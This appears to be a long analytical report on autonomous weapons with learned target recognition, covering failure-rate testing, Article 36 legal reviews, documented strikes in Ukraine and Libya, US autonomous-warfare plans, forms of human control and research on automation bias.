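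Using several kinds of sensor should make deception harder. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) presents a dataset of 3,726 samples, including metal and plastic versions of the same kinds of military vehicle. The materials heat up and reflect light differently, so a plastic tank that looks real to an ordinary camera may look fake in infrared. But every added sensor has its own weaknesses, and engineers must decide what the weapon does when the sensor readings conflict; the safest rule for civilians is to hold fire.

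Deception matters for testing because an enemy doesn't choose scenes at random. A detector that fails on one in 10,000 random scenes may fail every time on a scene the enemy has arranged to defeat it, and the enemy can reuse that scene.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose that engineers test a weapon many times and it never fails. They still can't conclude that its failure rate is zero, because they may not have tested it for long enough. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

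(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small *p* gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So 300 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials, or nearly seven months of testing day and night at ten minutes per trial. A single failure raises the number needed to about 47,000.

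A weapon also has to be considerably better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. One that fails on average once in 10,000 uses has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. For a weapon ten times as reliable, the chance is about 74%.

The calculation is simple, but engineers first have to decide what counts as a trial. This is difficult for false alarms because, as the calibration review points out, there is no obvious way to count what a detector correctly ignores in an empty image. A developer who treated every patch of every image as a trial could reach 30,000 trials within minutes. A more meaningful unit would be an encounter with an object that the weapon might attack, or a whole flight over an area with civilians.

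The trials must also be independent, and frames from the same video are not. The military test collection that Liezenga and colleagues used has 3,316 frames, but they come from only 80 videos. The models made many errors on it, but suppose a future detector made none. If every frame were an independent trial, the upper bound on the detector's failure rate would be about 0.09%. If each video amounts to only one trial, because its frames show much the same scene, the bound is nearly 4%, about 40 times higher.

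*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) notes that developers usually split one dataset at random, training on one part and testing on the other. When the data contain many nearly identical images, some will end up in both parts, and the test will partly measure how well the model has memorized its training data. The test will also contain no new places. Splitting by location or date, or collecting the test data separately, gives a harder and more informative test.

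### Why battlefield conditions break the assumptions

The rule of three over *n* bounds the failure rate only for the mix of conditions in the trials. If 1% of 30,000 trials take place in snow, those 300 trials, even without a failure, are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1% in snow. An army fighting in winter would then be relying on a bound a hundred times higher than the overall 1 in 10,000. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000 separately in ten kinds of terrain and weather, testers would need about 300,000 trials.

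Battlefield conditions also change after the tests. Vehicles get new armour and paint, shelling turns streets into rubble, refugees crowd roads that were empty, and both sides bring in equipment that nobody photographed beforehand. Copies of one model also share its mistakes, so their failures will not be independent. An average of one failure in 10,000 could mean long periods without failures followed by dozens in an afternoon.

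Simulation can supply many trials cheaply and is useful for finding failures. A simulated run without failures is weaker evidence, because it applies only to scenes like those in the simulator. Shaya notes that simulated radar images still differ from measured ones. Armed forces can also monitor a model after deployment, using software that compares incoming data with the training data and warns of a shift. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* argues that engineers should judge such software by its speed as well as its accuracy. Speed is essential for a weapon, because a warning that comes after impact can only protect people from later strikes.

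### Why retraining reopens the question

Developers can often repair a weakness by retraining the model on better data. Stein and colleagues used an image-editing program to add artificial camouflage to some of their training pictures, which raised the score on vehicles with real camouflage from 56.8 to 69.9 mAP without harming performance on uncamouflaged ones. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025), Fang, Jeon and colleagues created synthetic aerial images to adapt detectors to new regions and reported gains of 4% to 23% over training on the original region alone.

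Retraining a model for some conditions may change its performance in others. In Stein and colleagues' experiment, the scores for foliage and netting rose, but the score for multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor, fell from 75.4 to 70.9. That drop is small enough to be chance. Liezenga and colleagues found a clearer change when they retrained civilian models on drone images. Their best model's score on military footage from the air rose from 18.7 to 25.8, while its score on footage from the ground fell from 29.7 to 21.9.

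Retraining sometimes makes a model much more accurate on clear images but not in bad conditions. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues retrained the last part of a general image model to recognise 18 types of military vehicle, and its accuracy on clear images rose from 55.6% to 88.0%. They also tested it on images covered with increasing amounts of simulated snow. Their figures imply an average accuracy across all amounts of snow of about 30% before retraining and 32% after it. They ran each test once, so small differences mean little. Tests on clear images alone would not have shown how little the model improved in snow.

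After a targeting model is retrained, the earlier trials are evidence about the old version, which is no longer in the weapon. Engineers should run the new model on recorded images from the old tests, but those images become a less independent test each time engineers use scores on them to choose between versions. Showing convincingly that the failure rate is very low requires new trials, and an army in the middle of a war is unlikely to wait for them.

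### How an Article 36 review works

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty also covers a new means or method of warfare, so a state cannot avoid it merely by classifying a targeting system as software. States that buy weapons have the same duty as those that make them. The treaty does not specify who must carry out the review or how, or require states to publish the results.

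If a drone is designed to search an area for military lorries and attack them without further approval, officials first have to decide whether it is new and needs a legal review. Even if the airframe and warhead are old and only the recognition model is new, they should decide that it does, because the model changes what the drone can do. Lawyers, typically in the defence ministry or the armed forces, then review it and may work with engineers, officers and doctors. The review should start while the designers can still change the weapon.

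The reviewers next establish how the armed forces expect to use the weapon, because the same drone raises different legal questions on an empty desert front than in a city. They ask whether any treaty bans this kind of weapon outright, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects. Many states also consider damage to the environment. For an autonomous weapon, reviewers must also ask whether a commander who activates it could still distinguish between soldiers and civilians, judge proportionality and take precautions. The review covers normal or expected use, so reviewers do not have to foresee every possible misuse.

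For an ordinary bomb, reviewers can look at its accuracy and the effects of its warhead. For the lorry-hunting drone, they would need to know where the training images came from and which civilian vehicles they included. They would also need error rates for each kind of terrain, weather and viewing angle, with the number of independent trials behind each rate. They should ask how often high scores were correct, how well a model performs with the vehicle blanked out, and what the drone does when the image is poor or the target disappears. A lawyer can't assess most of this technical evidence alone, and a single accuracy figure from the manufacturer covers very little of it.

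The reviewers may approve the weapon, reject it, ask for changes or attach conditions. Conditions are often the most useful outcome, because most weapons could be used lawfully somewhere, and approval for the desert front does not show that the drone could be used lawfully in the city. The reviewers could confine the drone to areas without civilians, set a minimum threshold and limit how long it may search. A particular attack could still be unlawful under these conditions, so the commander has to assess each use.

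Few states are known to carry out such reviews, although Additional Protocol I has more than 170 parties. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the procedures of nine: Belgium, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but it reviews weapons under its own policy and requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons separately. The true number of states is probably higher than nine, because the list relied on governments' answers to a questionnaire and is almost nine years old. It is hard to say how much higher, because states may keep even the existence of a review secret.

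### Software updates and learning during use

Article 36 doesn't say when an updated weapon becomes a new one. The usual view is that a state must review a weapon again if a modification significantly changes its effects or the way it works. This is easy to apply to a larger warhead but harder to apply to software, because an update can change what a drone attacks without visibly changing the drone. The size of the update is also a poor guide to its importance. Review of a correction to the battery display can wait for the next routine check. Review shouldn't wait if the update changes the threshold for identifying a target, adds a class of target or retrains the recogniser, because these changes affect whom the weapon might kill.

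Changing how a weapon is used can matter as much as changing its software. Shaya tested the same network on bare soil and in a factory, and it was nearly always right in one setting and mostly wrong in the other. An army's reviewers should therefore reconsider a weapon when it is moved from the desert to a town, even if its code hasn't changed.

Lundgren and Wood point out that if a model learns during a mission, testers and reviewers never see the version that will choose the target. Reviewers could instead examine the learning process and ask for proof that it can't cross certain limits. Such proof is plausible for a model learning to steer in a crosswind, but much harder for one learning to recognise targets, where a small change may bring a new kind of civilian vehicle inside the target profile. It would be safer to let the weapon collect data during the mission but leave its model unchanged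 until engineers have retrained a copy, tested it and sent it back for review.

### Whether reviews can cope with learned systems

People who think reviews can adapt point out that weapons have never been perfectly predictable. Shells scatter, fuses fail, and reviewers have long had to judge expected effects from samples. A state could review a learned weapon at each stage of its development, approve one version for stated conditions, and decide in advance which updates require a full review and which need only repeat tests. The September 2026 elements also contain provisions on testing. Reviewers can ask for fixed safeguards around the learned part. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes software that blocks any attack outside the mission plan and records who authorised each attack, while leaving judgements of distinction and proportionality to the commander and legal officer. Under the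 paper's proposal, such a system would still need an Article 36 review.

Fixed safeguards are easier to test thoroughly than a recognition model. They could stop a drone from attacking the wrong town, but the drone could still attack a baker's lorry in the intended town.

Sceptics argue that the comparison with shells fails. A shell's scatter depends on physics that changes little from one country to the next, so measurements on a range remain useful in war. A recogniser's errors depend on what is in front of it, and the reviewer has no list of rules from which to predict how it will treat an untested object. Because enemies can also study the weapon, and it may be updated often, the reviewer may be certifying a failure rate that applied only on the test range. Sceptics conclude that a review can make a dangerous weapon appear legal.

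The strength of this objection depends on the weapon. A frozen model that searches for warships on the open sea will encounter few kinds of object, and testers can reproduce much of what it will encounter. For a drone that searches for lorries in inhabited areas, the tests would have to cover so many combinations of vehicle, place, weather and deception that nobody is likely to complete them. That is a reason for reviewers to reject the drone or restrict it to places without civilians, not to abandon reviews. The sceptics are more persuasive about institutions. Reviewers often work for the ministry that ordered the weapon, and outsiders usually cannot find out when they approve it on weak evidence.

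## Which systems have been built and used

Armies rarely disclose which of their weapons select their own targets, and from the ground, a strike by an autonomous drone looks much like one by a drone whose pilot marked the target. Most public knowledge comes from wreckage, manufacturers and officials on one side of a war. The table lists the main cases and the kind of evidence for each.

| System | What people did | What the machine did | Evidence |
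|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli Harpy; warship missile defences | Activated it and chose where it would operate | Detected a radar or an incoming missile and attacked | Long-established autonomous use that does not need learned targeting |
| Russian Molniya drone, Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Chose a petrol station and launched the drone | Navigated and apparently chose an object at the station | Strong forensic evidence of autonomy, but from one side |
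| Ukrainian drones with the TFL-1 module | Found and marked the target | Steered for the last few hundred metres | Confirmed terminal guidance |
| Ukrainian quadcopters near Bakhmut | Chose a sector and launched the drones | Searched, selected and attacked | A manufacturer's claim |
| Ukrainian tests in Crimea | Set up the tests | Selected targets | A former minister's statement |
| Russian V2U and Shahed MS001 | Not established | Carried a computer suited to recognising objects | Ukrainian statements, partly based on captured hardware |
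| Turkish Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Not established | May have attacked autonomously | Unverified report |

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

In July, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. The strike is the best-documented attack by a weapon that apparently used learned targeting to choose its own target. The drone was a Molniya, a fixed-wing aircraft that Russia mass-produces. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian investigators believe nobody was steering it. It flew in a group of about six drones, none of which transmitted radio signals. Drones of this kind had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and each carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars.

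The missing antennas prove little by themselves, because a drone without a radio link could be flying a route programmed before launch, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out. The better evidence came from the computer's unencrypted memory, where investigators found terrain images for navigation and code that they said showed which objects the drone had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

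According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone never reached the tanks because it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The immediate cause of the deaths was therefore a failure to avoid an obstacle, so the case is poor evidence about how well the model recognises targets. Russian operators had already chosen to attack a petrol station in a city, and better software would not have changed that decision.

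The investigators belong to one side of the war, and their findings have gaps. Reporters photographed the computers in two other, unexploded drones, but Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians. Kateryna Bondar, who studies military AI at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, considers it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this type, if the findings hold. In March 2025, she had told Nover for *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that "killer robots" were not yet deployed in Ukraine.

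Ukrainian investigators have linked the same Nvidia computer to three other Russian weapons. Military intelligence found the computer when it took apart a V2U, a loitering munition in combat use since February 2025. A Ukrainian general later said that the computer ran object recognition in the Shahed MS001, an upgraded long-range attack drone. Ukraine also reported one in the S-71M cruise missile. A computer of this type can also compare the ground below with stored maps, so finding one does not show that the weapon chose its own targets.

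### Ukraine's own tests

Ukrainians have described autonomous attacks by their own side too. Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian article based on a New Scientist report, cites Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, founder of the drone company Aero Center. About two years earlier, he said, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to a sector near Bakhmut, then switched to a mode called "Terminator" and attacked whatever their software recognised. The operators received no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones later found several dead soldiers and a destroyed lorry.

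If this is true, an autonomous weapon with learned targeting killed people well before the strike in Zaporizhzhia. But the account comes from a man whose company makes drones, and there is no video of the attack. A drone that arrives afterwards on an active front can't easily show what killed the soldiers it finds dead. Kokhanovskyi said that wider use had not followed because the defence ministry prohibits full autonomy in the last stage of an attack. An officer from a regiment that took no part in the test said that his unit always keeps an operator in control.

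Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea in 2026. Its targets were fuel storage and military equipment, and Meduza says nobody has reported deaths from those attacks. Fedorov's statement deserves more weight than a company's because he had been responsible for the armed forces, but it does not show how often the system chose the right targets.

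### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is probably the most famous case, although the evidence for it is weak. In 2021, a UN panel of experts described fighting in Libya the year before, in which forces allied with the government in Tripoli used drones to pursue retreating fighters. The panel named the Kargu-2, a quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM, and described weapons programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. Many headlines presented this as the first time a robot had killed someone on its own. According to Glavcom, there were no confirmed deaths.

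Investigators cannot classify the attacks in Libya without knowing whether a person picked each target before any loss of contact with the drones, and the panel's report does not establish this. Proof that the drones attacked without a link would not be enough, because terminal guidance also works without one.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Terminal guidance is the form of onboard recognition that armies have fielded in large numbers. Ukraine mostly adds it to first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots fly by watching video from the drone's camera. One widely used module is the TFL-1, from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. 24 Канал's *Украинский FPV-дрон с ИИ научился проводить атаки даже после потери связи* describes how it works on the Kolibri 10 Advance drone. The operator marks a target from up to a kilometre away, and the software then keeps the drone on course even if the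 radio link fails. The operator can change the aim point until the link fails. The makers say the module recognises objects as small as one square metre and follows vehicles moving at up to 80 km/h.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that dozens of Ukrainian units use the Lupynis, another drone with this module, and calls it autonomous. If an operator has marked the target, the drone is not an autonomous weapon as defined here, but the company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR that this kind of software can also let a drone choose a target. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard is more cautious in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. He describes existing systems as having "task-level autonomy", meaning software that tracks a target, helps with navigation or steers the last stretch.

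Public counts of such drones are rough. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that about 10,000 of the drones Ukraine bought, or 0.5%, had AI guidance, though the true number might be much higher. She estimated that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million. By November 2025 about 20 brigades were using the TFL-1, according to *Українські FPV-дрони отримали ШІ-наведення* (Інше ТВ, 2025), a Ukrainian summary of Le Monde's reporting. Neither the brigade count nor NPR's "dozens" of units shows whether Ukraine came close to a million AI-guided drones.

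The published hit rates come from people with very different access and interests.

| Who supplied the figure | What they compared or counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Strikes with and without autonomous navigation | From about 10–20% to about 70–80% |
| First unit to try the TFL-1 | Test launches | 10 hits in 10 |
| A pilot in Ukraine's Nemesis brigade | First combat launches with the TFL-1 | About half of 20 successful |
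| The makers of the Kolibri 10 Advance | Missions with and without the TFL-1 | 2 to 4 times as effective |

The first row is from CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which summarises the gain as three to four times. Its percentages imply a gain of three and a half to eight times, so they are best read as rough estimates. CSIS also says that precision is not very high, and that Ukrainian forces may accept a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target. 24 Канал notes that the makers have published little about how they reached their figure.

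The two results from individual units are more concrete, but they differ widely. One unit recorded ten hits in ten attempts during tests, which would be unlikely if the true hit rate were below about 74%. The other recorded ten in twenty in combat, where the enemy jams, hides and moves. That suggests a true rate between roughly 27% and 73%. Neither unit reported how ordinary drones did against the same targets, so the figures don't show how much of the success was due to the module.

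None of the four figures is a false positive rate. If an operator marks a farmer's tractor by mistake and the drone destroys it, the launch counts as a hit.

The module costs between $50 and $100, which Інше ТВ puts at no more than a tenth of the price of a typical FPV drone. At that price, it is attractive even if the more modest claims are right. Suppose a $1,000 drone hits one time in five, so each hit costs $5,000. Adding a $100 module that only doubles the hit rate lowers the cost per hit to $2,750. Each hit also takes fewer trained pilots and flights.

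### Why jamming favours onboard recognition

The pilot of an ordinary FPV drone needs a radio link that carries commands one way and video the other. A jammer drowns the commands in noise on the same frequency. In open air the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of distance, so the advantage of the jammer's signal over the pilot's at the drone is

(jammer's power ÷ pilot's power) × (distance to pilot ÷ distance to jammer)²

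If a drone is 10 km from its pilot and 500 m from a jammer with an equally powerful transmitter, the jammer's signal is 400 times as strong as the pilot's. At 100 m from the jammer, it is 10,000 times as strong. Radios can resist some jamming by changing frequency, but the jamming gets stronger as the drone approaches a target with a jammer beside it. Hills and buildings may also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends. The link therefore tends to fail in the last seconds, when a small steering error makes the drone miss.

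Onboard recognition works despite jamming because the camera and the computer need no link to a pilot. An army can also keep the link and make it immune to jamming by running an optical fibre from the drone to the pilot. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*, reports that such drones now make up 70% of those the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Jamming therefore doesn't force an army to give up human control. But fibre adds weight, limits range and can snag. 24 Канал reports that more and more Ukrainian companies are adding AI modules to counter jamming.

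Jamming may create pressure for more autonomy than terminal guidance provides. An operator must see a target to mark it, and CSIS gives an average recognition range of 1 km in combat, up from 300 m. If jamming cuts the link 3 km from the target, the operator has nothing to mark, and a drone without a fibre-optic cable can only fly to fixed coordinates or search by itself. Better enemy jamming therefore strengthens the case for letting the drone choose its target. Losing the link also ends human supervision, because the operator can no longer call off the attack if a civilian walks into view.

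### From combat footage to training data

Combat also produces the images used to train these models. The Ukrainian article *БПЛА наносят оккупантам 95% потерь на фронте* (NV) cites a Pentagon official's estimate that Ukraine will make 6 to 7 million small FPV attack drones in 2026. Each flight can produce a recording, and staff label the useful parts for developers to train a model on. Units then fly with the new model and bring back recordings of whatever caused it to make errors, such as a new type of netting. CSIS considers a constant supply of new data necessary because Russian forces keep changing their camouflage and decoys.

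Ukraine has built institutions around this cycle. In early 2026 Brave1, the government's defence-technology agency, opened a "Dataroom" with software from the American company Palantir. Developers can use it to train and test models on battlefield data in an environment that Brave1 controls. The early work concentrated on images of aerial targets such as Shahed drones, for use in interceptors. This was a comparatively safe place to start, because a mistaken shot at an object in the sky usually endangers fewer people than one at a vehicle in a village.

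Combat footage is likely to contain few civilian vehicles, because pilots film what they are about to attack. It may also preserve pilots' mistakes, because a video usually ends at impact. If staff assume that the pilot was right, a civilian lorry can enter the training data labelled as a military one.

Developers can also use simulation where they lack recordings. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, told the New York Times that the software in the Russian Molniya drone had been trained in virtual reality to follow specific objects. With this method, Russia could train a drone to recognize propane tanks without filming hundreds of real ones. The resulting model could be unreliable in real streets, for the same reasons that simulated tests are weak evidence of real performance.

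### Israel, China and Europe

Israel has the longest public record of the three because of the Harpy, and its military also uses decision-support systems. Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* cites a Financial Times report that an American company, Foundation Future Industries, was in talks to supply up to 1,000 humanoid robots for use in Gaza's tunnels, possibly in combat. The talks do not establish that the robots can fight or who would decide when they fire.

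Common Dreams also lists Chinese robot dogs with rifles, AI-powered drone swarms and unmanned combat vehicles, some of which have appeared in military exercises. Exercises can show that the hardware works, but spectators cannot tell whether software or a soldier with a tablet picks the target, and China has good reason to keep rivals uncertain. In Europe outside Ukraine and Russia, the clearest examples are defensive, such as the Dutch-designed Goalkeeper, a gun that has protected warships from missiles for decades.

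### The American build-up

The United States has put more effort into buying cheap drones in quantity than into any single autonomous weapon. Its Replicator initiative, announced in 2023, was meant to field thousands of inexpensive autonomous systems within two years. The Pentagon's current drone programme has $1.1 billion and will have ordered just under 200,000 drones by February 2027, according to Travis Metz, the official cited by NV. Ukraine produces about that many FPV drones in twelve days. If the whole sum goes on drones, each will cost about $5,500, several times the price of a typical Ukrainian one. These figures don't show how many of the drones will recognise targets, or how many could attack without an operator.

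On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed a new headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from all the services. Two weeks later, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that each service would also set up its own component of the command. Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers of the Army or Navy, to speed up the adoption of drones and robots.

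In early December the command was still a plan. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained a memo of 30 November from the team that is setting it up. It states that the command's mission has official approval and sets these dates:

- **4 December 2026**: send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services to create career fields for robotics
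- **31 December 2026**: consult Congress about the command's powers to buy equipment
- **7 January 2027**: nominate a commander
- **1 October 2027**: reach initial operational capability, the point at which the command can begin limited work

Congress must authorise a new combatant command. If it does not, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo. Part of the project could therefore go ahead without legislation. The memo's mission statement is about building and sustaining "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". That description fits remotely piloted drones as well as autonomous ones, so the command's name is weak evidence of how much targeting it will leave to machines.

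### Whether such weapons "are already here"

Campaigners now often describe autonomous weapons as a reality. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International calls them "no longer a hypothetical future threat" and cites growing reports of testing, integration and deployment. Common Dreams states that systems able to find, select and strike targets have been deployed on battlefields around the world since 2021. It cites the strike in Zaporizhzhia and a number of Chinese systems, some of them shown in exercises.

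*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, an Associated Press report carried by CNA on the Geneva conference in November 2026, is more restrained. It quotes activists as saying that drones able to strike independently have been used "in some select instances", and adds that there has been no widespread rollout. This fits the evidence from Ukraine much better, although the agency does not say that it checked the instances itself.

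Other reporting understates the autonomy already in use. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) describes AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza as still under remote human control, and mentions experts who think autonomous ones are months away. The description fits most drones in Ukraine, but the article omits the findings from Zaporizhzhia three months earlier and Fedorov's statement about Crimea.

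Weapons that pick their own targets, such as mines and the Harpy, have been used for decades. Weapons with learned targeting have probably been used too, based on one well-documented strike and several less certain accounts. Armies do not routinely send out weapons with learned targeting to choose targets, since the systems in wide use still depend on a person to mark targets.

More autonomous attacks may have occurred than have been publicly documented. A drone that works as intended destroys its computer on impact, and witnesses can't see which software mode it was in. Ukrainian investigators learned what they did about the Molniya partly because some of the drones failed to explode and their computers were not encrypted. Encryption is cheap, and once Russia adds it, autonomous strikes will be much harder to prove.

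## How human control works and how it breaks down

A person can control a weapon by approving each attack in advance, by watching the weapon and stopping it if necessary, or by setting limits before activation on what it may attack, where, for how long and how many times. Armed forces often combine these methods. With any of them, the person can officially be in control but have hardly any influence on who dies. The best-documented examples come from decision-support systems, where a human formally approves every strike.

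### Approval, supervision and limits set beforehand

| Form of control | What the person must know | Time needed | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each attack | What the target is, who is near it and what destroying it would achieve | Enough to examine the evidence on each target, which may be minutes or days | Too many targets, tight deadlines, or a screen that shows a conclusion without the evidence |
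| Supervising, with power to stop | What the weapon is about to attack and what a mistake would look like | Less than the time between selection and impact | Speed, too many weapons to watch, boredom, jamming |
| Setting limits beforehand | Who will be in the area while the weapon is active, and how often its model errs there | Hours or days before launch, none afterwards | Old intelligence, or civilians arriving after launch |

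Approval and supervision differ most when the person does nothing. If the person is distracted or loses the radio link, a weapon that needs approval does not attack, but a supervised weapon does, unless engineers have designed it to stop when it loses contact.

Supervision also depends on having enough time to intervene. Suppose a drone selects a lorry 1 km away and flies at 100 km/h, so that it hits the lorry after 36 seconds. A supervisor who needs 10 seconds to notice the selection, 20 to judge it and 2 to send the stop command has 4 seconds to spare. If the drone selects the lorry at 500 m, it arrives after 18 seconds, too soon for the supervisor to stop it. Adding drones leaves less time for each check. If each drone selects a target every five minutes and each check takes 30 seconds, ten drones take up all of the supervisor's time, and even two can select targets at the same moment.

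Limits set beforehand need neither a radio link nor quick reactions, but some still depend on the model recognizing targets correctly. A limit on target type can fail when the model misidentifies a target. A cap on the number of strikes holds even then, so a drone allowed two strikes can make at most two wrongful ones. Limits on area and duration also hold, because enforcing them requires only navigation and a clock.

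### "Meaningful human control" and its rivals

The group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, and by 2014 it was a central theme of the Geneva talks, according to Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025). The phrase still has no accepted definition. Liu and Xu cite Boardman and Butcher (2019), who define it as the capacity to make informed choices in enough time to influence a system and so get the desired result or reduce harm. This definition is useful because someone can check each part of it. For example, an approver who cannot see the evidence is not informed, and a supervisor with 18 seconds doesn't have enough time.

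The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase "meaningful human control" a theoretical basis in 2018. They drew on an account of moral responsibility with two conditions: the mechanism that produces an action must respond to reasons for and against it, and the person must own that mechanism, in the sense of being answerable for it. Suppose a drone attacks a lorry that is carrying flour. If neither the drone nor anyone connected to it can find out about the flour and act on that information, the attack does not respond to the reason that matters most, even if an officer pressed a button. Conversely, people could have meaningful control over a weapon that nobody steers if it reliably held fire for the same reasons they would.

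The United States has criticised the term "meaningful human control" as subjective and ambiguous. Its own policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but "appropriate" is no more precise than "meaningful". The two standards differ in that judgement can be complete before launch, whereas control suggests that someone can still influence the weapon afterwards.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that "control" is the wrong model because it assumes fairly primitive machines and a commander who micromanages them. Their alternative comes from mission command, a philosophy that NATO and many Western armies profess. The commander states the purpose of an operation and sets the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve that purpose. In Australian doctrine, their example, the commander delegates the details but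 keeps responsibility, authority and accountability.

The last column of this table applies each standard to a drone that searches a road for military lorries and attacks them without asking.

| Standard | Who uses it | Would it allow the drone? |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Article 36, other campaigners and many governments | On a strict reading, no, because a person must confirm each target; on a looser one, only within tight limits of place and time |
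| Appropriate levels of human judgment | The United States | Yes, if commanders and operators exercised suitable judgement in using it |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | The GGE, whose September 2026 elements have their own clause on control | Perhaps on an empty road at the front, but hardly in a town |
| Meaningful human command | Hepworth and colleagues | Yes, if it stays within the commander's intent and accepted risk |

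The case for command is good where delay would be fatal and the machine's task is narrow. But mission command depends on a lieutenant understanding what the operation is for. If a village she has been ordered to attack turns out to be full of refugees, she can see that the order no longer makes sense, and she can be put on trial if she carries it out anyway. A recognition model has only a list of classes and a threshold, so it cannot recognise that an order has stopped making sense. Hepworth and colleagues answer "yes and no" when they ask whether machines can satisfy several principles of mission command. Until machines come closer to satisfying them, a commander who delegates to a drone as he would to a lieutenant is relying on judgement that the drone does not have.

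### Automation bias in battle and in experiments

All of these standards assume that a person will sometimes disagree with the machine. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system could overrule it but did not do so before two fatal shootdowns of friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic query about whether it was friendly. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry also noted that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. On 2 April, the system mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, and another battery shot it down, killing the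 pilot.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators were trained to trust the software. That approach suited an attack by many missiles at once, but no such attack came. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft during the war, so 18% of their engagements were against friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles, even a very low false positive rate was likely to lead to an attack on a friendly aircraft, just as most of a good detector's detections are wrong on a road with few tanks.

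*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, examined who is most prone to such errors through a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI system, and all could change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The result suggests that a short familiarisation course could make operators more likely to trust AI too much. However, the participants were members of the public who faced no physical danger, so the findings may not apply to military operators in combat.

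An experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, also published in 2024, more closely resembled a decision to kill. Participants in a simulated drone mission briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, then had to decide from memory whether an image showed an enemy or a civilian and whether to fire. A robot gave them random advice. When the advice contradicted their decisions, participants reversed them in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

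In the 2025 paper *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check an AI system's suggestions in a non-military image-labelling task. Participants who had to correct the errors they reported accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to report them. Paying people for accuracy had no consistent effect, but people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Officers would probably also accept more wrong suggestions if they could approve a target with one click but had to explain every rejection in writing.

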